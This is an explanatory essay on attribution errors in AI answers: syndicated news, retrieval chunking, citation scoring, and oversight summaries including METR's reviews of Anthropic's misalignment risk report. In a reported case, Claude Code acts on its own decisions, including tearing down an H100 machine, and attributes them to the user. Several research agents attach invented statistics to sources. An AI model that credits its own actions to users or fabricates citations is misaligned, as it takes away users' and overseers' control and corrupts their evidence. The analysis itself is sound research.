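News articles are often republished. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were other syndicated articles, which one outlet had licensed to another. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login notices. Removing that text hardly changed the 18.9%, which is probably too low because many articles' near-copies were not among the 200,000 searched.

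Counting facts instead of whole articles gives a more extreme result. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) found that each piece of news cited in AI answers appeared at an average of 22.4 publishers, only one of which had originated it.

The EBU's toolkit has a category for answers that misidentify whose words a page carries, called "incorrect attribution of secondary/syndicated content". Its example is Perplexity's answer about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which used the phrase "According to RTBF" even though RTBF's articles came almost entirely from news agencies and carried joint bylines such as "[RTBF] with AFP".

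The phrase leaves out the agency that gathered the figures, though it isn't exactly false, since RTBF published them and so vouched for them to some extent. A model also couldn't tell from a joint byline which sentences to credit to the agency. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of how one news agency reuses others' sentences, found that the reused sentences mostly appear in the middle of articles and that the agency often paraphrases, summarises or splits them. No tag or quotation mark shows where the borrowed text begins.

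A model that misses this layer may also count one source several times. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. These are the percentages of 80 false claims that the models accepted:

| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
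| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they reprint one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation. Llama's acceptance of the claims depended on the number of outlets, and it accepted none when the same three reports came from one outlet. It counted three outlets as three speakers, and the note explaining the difference did not help.

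Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero is too low, because three reprints are worth about as much as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims based on one report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. They did not test newer models.

### A forum joke in Google's AI Overviews

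In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, included advice to add non-toxic glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. Internet users traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier. Google later said AI Overviews had sometimes drawn on sarcastic forum posts, and it had limited the use of such material in answers that could give misleading advice.

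The model lost the attribution. "A Reddit user joked that you could add glue" would have been accurate and harmless. Keeping the username would probably not have been enough, because plenty of cooking advice on forums is serious. The model also had to recognise that the user was joking, which requires understanding the speaker as well as identifying them. It is unclear whether losing the page's structure contributed to the error.

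AI answers still draw on forum posts. In the broadcasters' 2025 study, ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread to explain why people in eastern Germany vote for the AfD, a far-right party. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI Overviews relied on more user-generated content than ordinary search results did. The paper puts the audience of AI Overviews at 2.5 billion people a month.

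*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) comes closest to measuring an error rate. It compared the claims in AI Overviews with the pages they cited and found 11% of the claims inconsistent. The researchers did not collect user-generated pages, so they could not check claims that cited them. If all of those claims matched their sources, the inconsistent share would fall to about 5%.

That figure is weak evidence that the glue problem has gone away. The study excluded the kind of page the joke came from and checked only whether an answer agreed with its source. The glue advice would have passed, because it agreed with its source. A test for this mistake would have to check who made the claim and whether they meant it, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI Overviews.

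### The conversation around the page

A retrieved page usually arrives as the output of a tool, such as a search program, and sits in the same stream of text as the user's requests and the model's own earlier messages. Markers show where each part begins and whose it is. If a model loses track of these markers, it can credit its own words to the user.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, reports seeing this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude told itself that Dwyer's typos were intentional, published the work with them, and then insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction. Dwyer also collected two cases from other people. In one, Claude decided to "tear down" a machine with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and attributed the order to the user. In the other, it asked whether to save its progress and treated its own question as the user's approval.

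This is one user's account, supported by screenshots, and it doesn't show how often the mistake happens. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. The account includes no reply from Anthropic.

Dwyer first blamed the software around the model, which might have labeled Claude's messages as the user's. In that case, Claude would have correctly read a mislabeled conversation. Readers then reported similar mistakes with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was near the maximum length the model could handle. These reports make a fault in one company's software a less complete explanation.

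The error could also come from the model, since Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer whose text they are reading partly from its style as well as its markers. The exact text sent to the model would help to settle which explanation is right in a given case. The software made the mistake if that text labels "Shall I commit this progress?" as the user's message, and the model did if it labels the question as Claude's.

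## Retrieval systems that record where a passage came from

A retrieval system can lose track of a speaker at any step between the document and the cited answer. Developers now attach a title, a section heading or a summary to each passage, which makes the right passage easier to find, but no published system or benchmark seems to record who is speaking inside a passage. Citations don't solve this problem, because they don't reliably show where an answer came from. In a November 2026 experiment on six small models, between 1% and 16% of the claims tested came from the model's memory, and the larger models still cited a passage for nearly all of those claims.

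### What each step can lose

A RAG system works in up to six steps. Here is what could happen to the page from *Cases on Negligence* at each one:

| Step | What the system does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Splits the document into passages | A cut after "In her brief she argues:" separates Doyle from her argument. |
| Index | Turns each passage into a vector, and often lists its words too | The second passage does not contain the name "Doyle", so a search for the case may miss it. |
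| Retrieve | Picks the passages that best match the question | A passage about a runaway truck in another case ranks higher. |
| Compress | Shortens the passages (many systems skip this) | A summary drops "testified through an interpreter". |
| Generate | Has a model write the answer | The model states Doyle's argument as fact, or answers from memory. |
| Cite | Links the answer to a passage or document | The link looks the same whether the words are Harmon's, Doyle's or Duarte's. |

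The cut may do the most damage. In plain text, the second passage would read:

> The driver had ample time to act. Ana Duarte, who stood beside the truck, testified through an interpreter: "The brake had been off for an hour." We cannot accept that account. According to the driver's log, he arrived twenty minutes before the accident.

The first sentence of this passage is Doyle's, and Harmon rejects her whole account. Someone who read only this passage could think the court finds that the driver had ample time and rejects only the witness's estimate of an hour, especially since twenty minutes sounds like ample time. A model could read the passage carefully and still get the ruling wrong, because the words that would correct this mistake are in another passage.

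The simplest remedy is to keep documents whole instead of splitting them into passages. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) advises developers to put the entire collection in the prompt if it is under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Some models now accept several times as much, but a law library still would not fit. Keeping documents whole doesn't guarantee correct attribution either, since Gemini dropped attributions even when Hagar and colleagues gave it all their documents at once.

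### A record for the casebook passage

A system could prevent the mistake by making a record of the page before cutting it. Two fields would be the same for the whole passage. The container is *Cases on Negligence*, and the section is Judge Harmon's opinion in *Doyle v. Marsh Haulage*. The other two fields change from statement to statement:

| Exact position | Words | Attribution chain |
|---|---|---|
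| Characters 1–107 | From "The driver had" to "an interpreter:" | ⟨editor, Harmon, Doyle⟩ |
| Characters 109–145 | "The brake had been off for an hour." | ⟨editor, Harmon, Doyle, interpreter, Duarte⟩ |
| Characters 147–254 | From "We cannot accept" to "the accident." | ⟨editor, Harmon⟩ |

This record would let a model attribute the first sentence to Doyle and infer that "that account" probably means hers. A single speaker field for the whole passage could not show this. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes authors, titles and timestamps as standard metadata, but an author field identifies only the outermost speaker, here the casebook's editor.

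The record omits Harmon's rejection of Doyle's account, which is harmless here because the passage includes that rejection. If the passage ended just before "We cannot accept that account", the system would also need a field for Harmon's stance.

Software can record the container, section and position of each passage as it cuts a document into passages. Character positions may be unreliable on scanned pages. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a system for such pages in which the model quotes its evidence and software then finds the quoted words on the page. If the model altered the quotation, the software might find no match, which would be a useful warning.

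The attribution chain is much harder to record, because someone has to read the page to work it out. For a large collection, that would have to be a model, and the models in the FactBank experiment were poor at finding nested sources. A model given the whole page would probably do better than those models, which saw only single sentences. But if it made a mistake, every later step would rely on the wrong name. Recording the exact position partly guards against this, since a reader can check the original words.

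### Adding context to passages

Most published remedies add text to a passage before the system indexes it. In Anthropic's method, a model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the passage fits. For example, if a passage reads only "the company's revenue grew by 3%", the model adds an introduction naming the company and the quarter.

Anthropic tried this on several kinds of material, including code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how much of the relevant material was missing from the top 20 passages:

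| Method | Relevant material missed |
|---|---|
| Plain passages | 5.7% |
| Context added | 3.7% |
| Context added, plus keyword search | 2.9% |
| Context added, plus keyword search and a second model that reorders the results | 1.9% |

Keyword search and reordering would also help with plain passages, so the added context does not deserve credit for the whole improvement.

The prompt asked for context that would make the passage easier to find, so the model had no particular reason to name the speaker. For the casebook, it might write that the passage comes from a case about a runaway truck. That would help the search, but Doyle's argument would still read as the court's. A developer could add a line to the prompt asking for the speakers, but this seems to be untested.

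The added text also comes from another source, the model that generated it. If a system doesn't mark where that text ends, the answering model could quote it as part of the casebook. Anthropic suggests that distinguishing the added text from the original passage may improve the answers.

Reuter and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation on contracts and privacy policies. A model wrote one summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the system attached it to every passage from that document. The summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document.

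Their results also show that the problem can be severe when documents resemble each other. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the passages an ordinary system retrieved came from the wrong agreement. Asked about an agreement with a company called Evelozcity, the system returned the heading of one with ROI Corporation. With the summaries, it found the right agreement and a relevant clause.

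Anthropic had tried document summaries too and reported "very limited gains". Both results may be right. Non-disclosure agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as the parties' names, so a summary that gives the names helps a lot. Novels and computer programs are easier to tell apart without a summary.

Two legal experts helped Reuter and colleagues write a prompt for more detailed summaries, covering points such as the parties and how each agreement defined confidential information. Lawyers would find these summaries more informative, but they did not improve the system's searches. One possible reason is that a small model cannot represent so much detail well in a single vector. If so, putting a long attribution chain into the text of every passage could make searches worse, and it might be better to add the chain only after retrieval.

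Document summaries cannot solve the casebook problem, because every passage in the book would get the same one, but summaries of the surrounding text might. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a system that groups passages into overlapping windows of four and attaches a summary of the window to individual passages. If the window included the passage before the cut, its summary could show that Doyle was arguing.

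### Section headings and cross-references

A document's structure can supply context, so a model doesn't have to write it. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) splits statutes at section boundaries and puts the path to each section at the top of the passage, as in "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" (CrPC is India's Code of Criminal Procedure). It puts the path in the text itself because ordinary embedding models, which turn passages into vectors, don't use metadata stored separately. When a section refers to another provision, the system adds that provision's content too.

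In tests by Singh and colleagues, the right section was among the top five results for 80.4% of 501 questions about the criminal code, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary system. On India's civil procedure code, the figure rose from 15.8% to 25.9%. The new way of dividing and labelling the text accounted for 88% of the first gain and 73% of the second. A better search method accounted for the rest. The tests measured only whether the system found the right text, not whether a model then answered correctly.

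Statutes are an easy case for this method because the legislature is the only speaker. The law and section provide nearly all the information about where a sentence came from. Court opinions are harder. In the Dutch loan dispute that Sheth and colleagues describe, a path built from headings would have attributed the borrower's claim to the court.

### What compression does to the links

Some systems shorten the retrieved passages before a model reads them, usually to save tokens. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) compares several methods of doing this. One kind selects whole sentences and keeps an identifier for each, so a citation can still lead back to the original. RECOMP writes a new summary, with no record of which sentences it drew on. LLMLingua-2 deletes individual words, and in the paper's set-up it kept no identifiers either.

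A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered 944 factual questions and cited the shortened text. Mody measured precision, which here is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they follow, first against the text the model had seen and then against the original passages:

| Compression | Text kept | Precision against the text the model saw | Precision against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
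| None | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 49% | 49% |
| Rewritten summary | 8% | 86% | 12% |
| Deleted words | 26% | 53% | 10% |

The rewritten summaries score best on the first measure and nearly worst on the second. A high score against the summary shows that the answer agrees with the summary, but not that the summary agrees with its sources. Mody calls it "attribution laundering" when people treat the first kind of agreement as evidence of the second.

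The 12% does not mean that the sources failed to support the other 88%. Since the summaries had no identifiers, software had to guess their sources. It tested each of the ten most similar sentences separately, so a summary that correctly combined two sentences could fail. On average, it found a source for only 41% of the summary text. The same model chose the sources and scored the citations, and no human checked its judgments. Mody says the overall direction of the error is unknown.

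For layered sources, the difference in design matters more than the exact scores. When a program selects a sentence from the casebook, the sentence's identifier can lead to a record of its speakers. A rewritten sentence such as "The driver had time to act because the brake had been off for an hour" merges Doyle's argument with Duarte's testimony, and nothing connects it to either. Selection still needs the record, because selecting only "The driver had ample time to act" without it would leave the model as badly informed as the original cut did, even with the right identifier.

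### Three questions about a citation

Suppose a model answers that the driver in *Doyle* had ample time to act, and cites the casebook passage. Scores for citations tend to blur three questions about such an answer:

| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | It seems to, because it contains the same words. |
| Did the answer come from the passage? | Presumably, because the case is imaginary and no model could remember it. |
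| Whose claim is it? | Doyle's, but the answer presents it as fact. |

Most automatic scorers measure only support, and their reliability varies widely. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, audited eight of them. Some compare words, some compare vectors, and others, called entailment models, judge whether one text implies another.

In one test, the researchers took 1,309 sentences from model answers written by people. For each sentence, they mixed the passages that belonged to its question with five passages from other questions, chosen because they shared the most words with it. These are the percentages of cases in which a wrong passage beat all the right ones:

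| Scorer | Wrong passage won |
|---|---|
| Semantic encoder (compares meanings as vectors) | 6.6% |
| Encoder and word overlap combined | 8.1% |
| Word overlap | 22.5% |
| Entailment model (smaller sample) | 41.5% |

In this test, a passage counted as "right" if it belonged to the same question, and nobody checked whether it supported the sentence. The test therefore shows how easily a scorer confuses similar passages, which is the problem that Evelozcity's agreement posed.

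Ding and colleagues also compared the scorers with human judgments of whether a passage supported an answer. They measured agreement with AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One entailment model reached 90% on a set of short answers but 53% on a set of long ones. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using vectors, reached 69% on the short answers and 91% on the long ones.

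None of the eight scorers stayed close to the best on all four sets of answers. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against evidence, was the most consistent. Asking a large language model to judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best. Ding and colleagues recommend testing a scorer on the kind of material it will judge. For court opinions, the test should include passages where the court quotes an argument it rejects.

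### Right answers with wrong citations

Even when a model answers correctly, it may point to the wrong place. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, gave 20 models page images from 711 PDFs, which averaged 41 pages. The models had to answer 1,897 questions and draw a box around the evidence for each answer. A model passed a question only if both the answer and the citation were good enough. These are some of the results, out of 100:

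| Model | Answer score | Answer and citation both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The first column is an average grade that gives partial credit, while the second is the percentage of questions passed, so the difference between them is not the exact share of right answers with wrong citations. Comparing models shows more clearly that good answers don't guarantee good citations. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed less than a quarter as many questions.

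Citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35% to 52% of failures, while imprecise boxes accounted for only 1% to 5%. Most of the rest were wrong answers. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, and the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro suggests that the gap can shrink quickly.

### Whether the answer came from the passage

A passage can support a claim that the model actually took from memory. To find out how often this happens, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the passages and asked each question again. Their method had three steps:

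1. Find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false number throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Repeat the question. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original, it used its memory.

They ran this on six open-weight models, with 800 questions each:

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
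|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the text. An entailment model could not tell the two kinds of claim apart better than chance, even though the edited passages no longer contained the number in the claim. The task is harder in ordinary use because when a model's memory agrees with the passage, even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

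The percentages depend on how far the new number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5 7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the new date was off by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source, which is different from ignoring a believable one.

In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the number in the passage and the number it had learned in training, and included an objection that the source seemed to be wrong. This is better than giving either number alone because it separates the document's claim from what the model had learned. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

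Three people judged 120 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority view matched the label 83% of the time. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims the model made from memory without editing the passages, by comparing the model's predictions with and without them. This worked better than checking whether the passages supported the claim, but not well enough to flag claims in practice. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

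In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) offer a possible explanation from studying the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and checked whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. This technique, called activation patching, shows which parts of a model affect a given behaviour.

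Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. An early part of the model appeared to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. Changing the internal values at that one word could restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the citation can come from a process that runs alongside answering, rather than from the model having taken the answer from the document.

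Van Dort and Heuss could also control the behaviour. Strengthening the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unnecessary ones. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions with a single fact.

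If other models also rely on matching names, they are poorly suited to layered sources. When asked about Duarte, they would tend to cite any passage that mentions her, whether she is speaking or someone is disputing what she said.

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what models cite with what they use. Their method picks out parts of the input using the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part) as it writes. They hid parts of the input, replacing sound with silence or text with blanks, and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. On audio clips, hiding the parts OmniTrace picked reduced that likelihood more than hiding the parts the model cited for all three models tested, and about twice as much for one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model's citations did better on documents, where, for individual sentences, hiding the cited passages had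 nearly as much effect as hiding the ones OmniTrace picked.

### Showing users the links

More specific citations could help people catch these mistakes, if they use them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that links each claim in an answer to matching claims in scientific papers. A model breaks each paper into claims, and the system stores each claim with its supporting sentences, citation and section name. The system also breaks each answer into claims and looks for matches among the stored claims. The screen shows which claims in the answer have support, which have none, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

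In the study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface that highlighted source text for another. In each task, they had to improve a draft of about 300 words that an AI model had written about four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
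|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 73% | 75% |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but it did not make them edit its drafts more. The differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the other two differences were not.

The conditions made careful checking harder. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said the time limit had led to more dependence on the AI. The measure of editing is also crude, since a person who checks a draft thoroughly and finds it correct will leave it unchanged. Nor does it show whether the edits were good. Still, a speaker field in a side panel may not change what people do, and they would have less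 to do if "Doyle argues" appeared in the answer itself.

PaperTrail's way of storing claims could also lose track of who made them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues told the model to write claims as plain statements that make sense out of context. Scientific introductions often report other people's findings, sometimes to dispute them. If the model turned "Smith argues that small crews are safer" into "Small crews are safer", the system would store Smith's view as a claim of the paper that cites it. The model was also told to stay faithful to the text, which may prevent some of this. Martin-Boyle and colleagues checked how well it found claims, but not whether it kept track of who made them.

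### The missing speaker field

The systems and tests covered here record the section, the sentence or even the box on the page where words appear, but their descriptions mention no field for who said them. They could lead a user to the right lines of the casebook without showing that the lines are Doyle's.

The omission would matter even more for spoken material. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things and stores a pointer to the origin of every record. According to the paper, users cannot check a claim about what somebody said in their own kitchen, because their memory is what the assistant is there to support. If a nurse and a neighbour had both talked about the user's pills in the same conversation, the user would need to know which of them had said to stop taking the pills, and a pointer to the conversation would not show that.

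Researchers could test a speaker field using Pareti's collection of news articles, which already marks who said what. They could cut the articles into passages and ask a model the same questions with four versions of each passage: plain text, text with the article's title and date, text with speakers marked by human annotators, and text with speakers identified by a model. They would then measure how often the answers credited the right person. The third version would show how much correct speaker labels help, and the fourth how much of that benefit remains when a model supplies the labels.

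## Summaries of evidence for people who oversee

Regulators, auditors, judges and safety reviewers often make decisions from a summary because they don't have time to read all the evidence. A summary can describe every test result correctly and still mislead them by crediting a result to the wrong speaker, since a company's claim about its own product is weaker evidence than an outsider's. When several AI agents write the summary together, each one adds another chance of losing track of who said what.

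### The same result from two speakers

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a company may release a chatbot. The company has built a filter to stop the chatbot from helping with cyberattacks. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter works, and will allow the release if that rises to 80%. The regulator then reads that the filter passed every test.

How much this should change the regulator's mind depends on how often the same speaker would have reported the same thing about a filter that doesn't work. Say an independent tester would report a clean pass for 90% of working filters and 10% of useless ones, while the developer would report one for 95% and 60%. The developer's 60% is high because it chooses the tests, can adjust the filter until it passes them, and doesn't have to publish failures. (All these numbers are invented.)

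Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(works | report) = P(report | works) × P(works) / [P(report | works) × P(works) + P(report | fails) × P(fails)]

For the tester, this is 0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 90%. For the developer, it is 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5), or about 61%.

The regulator should therefore allow the release if the tester reported the result, and refuse it if the developer did. If a summary describes the tests accurately but credits the developer's result to the tester, the regulator will allow the release believing there is a 10% chance that the filter fails, when the real chance is 39%.

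Other routes give other answers:

| How the result reached the regulator | Probability that the filter works |
|---|---|
| The tester reported it. | 90% |
| The developer hired three testers and passed on one clean pass without mentioning the others. | 79% |
| The summary names nobody, and either speaker is equally likely. | 73% |
| The developer reported it. | 61% |

The 79% figure is the reason to record the whole attribution chain. The regulator reads a genuine statement by an independent tester, but the developer chose which tester to quote. If each of the three testers has a 10% chance of passing a useless filter, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one will pass it.

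Regulators can also count one result twice. If the developer only repeats what the tester found, the probability stays at 90%, but a regulator who treated the two statements as separate evidence would arrive at 93%. The smaller models that treated reprinted news stories as confirmation made a similar mistake.

In practice nobody knows these percentages, so an overseer has to judge how far to trust each speaker. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, discusses what that judgment could rest on. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. One consideration is incentives, since outside scientists would suffer if humanity lost control of AI but gain much less from faster development than an AI company's employees do.

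Independence isn't enough, though, because a company could hire a friendly evaluator. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good. Cotra therefore wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could interpret the evidence themselves.

Cotra's essay includes a note that its views are not those of Cotra's employer, METR, so a summary that began "METR argues" would attribute them to the wrong speaker.

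### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document, the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

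Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic also claims that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder or already known kinds of misalignment.

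In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

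The reason the risk is low matters to an overseer because it affects whether the risk will stay low. Good safeguards may keep it low when Anthropic builds a stronger model, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, it will probably rise as they improve. A regulator who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic could wait too long before checking again.

METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They gave a second opinion on the company's evidence and collected none of their own. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor edits after its comments but kept all their conclusions.

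Anthropic's report also contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so a model asked what "the review" concluded could report the opinion of Anthropic's own model instead of METR's.

Here are two constructed summaries of the October review, neither of which anybody published:

| Constructed summary | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewers found that Anthropic's safeguards keep catastrophic risk low. | METR accepted the rating mainly for another reason, and had only Anthropic's evidence. |
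| Anthropic concedes that its report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. | The criticism is METR's. |

The first would reassure a regulator too much, and the second would make Anthropic seem to have abandoned its own argument. Both use material from the documents, so a reader who checked for familiar phrases would find most of them.

A better summary is only a few words longer: "Anthropic rates the risk low. METR agrees, mainly because the models are not capable enough, but thinks the report's evidence is inadequate." For comparison, a real heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summed up the review as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading correctly attributes the verdict to METR and keeps both halves of it, but "affirms" is stronger than a best guess, and METR's reason is missing.

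METR has split its verdict like this before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of models automating research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's previous report, from February. In November, it covered the same subject again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | What METR accepted | What METR disputed |
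|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated R&D | Very low | The rating, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release | Whether the report's own evidence supported it |
| October, misalignment | Low | The rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | Whether the report could rule out misalignment, or its methods detect a higher risk |
| November, automated R&D | Low | The rating | Whether the models were still below an early warning threshold |

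The summary "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be true of all three but would leave out everything in the last column. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

In the May review, METR also found a small mistake about who said what. When Anthropic summarised an internal survey on how people used its model, it counted one missing response as a "no", which credits somebody with an answer they never gave. METR also thought the sample was too small, and one wrong "no" can matter in a small survey.

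In November, METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgment instead of on evidence they could check themselves.

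### Errors in systems of several agents

An overseer who asks an AI system for a report may get a summary of summaries. Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, usually divide the work among several agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit, the top three such systems on an open-source leaderboard in May 2026.

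All three systems have searchers, which condense web search results, and researchers, which turn them into notes with citations. An orchestrator then assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes one chapter at a time.

Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received, not with the original web pages. An agent that faithfully repeats another agent's invention therefore passes. A sentence could fail in four ways:

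- Its inputs do not support it, which the researchers call a hallucination.
- It relies on an input that had no citation.
- Its inputs had citations, but it has none.
- It has some citations but not all the ones it needs.

They took 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each. GPT-5 mini did the judging. These are the percentages of sentences, or of copied snippets, with a mistake:

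| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy snippets from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarise one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarise all the results of a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Write a chapter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that handled one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than agents that combined several. This is encouraging for overseers who want an agent to summarise a single report, but less so if they need it to weigh a company's claims against a tester's.

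Many errors reached the final reports. Citations supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

To find where these errors began, Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards from a faulty sentence in the final report. If the orchestrator's inputs supported the sentence and its citations, they checked the agent that had supplied those inputs, and so on until they found a mistake. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit to the orchestrator.

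That may overstate the orchestrator's share. The search works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both the researcher and the orchestrator got something wrong, only the orchestrator gets the blame.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the wrong document, giving the system's own notes instead of a web page. In one chain of agents, a searcher made up a claim and the next two agents passed it on unchanged.

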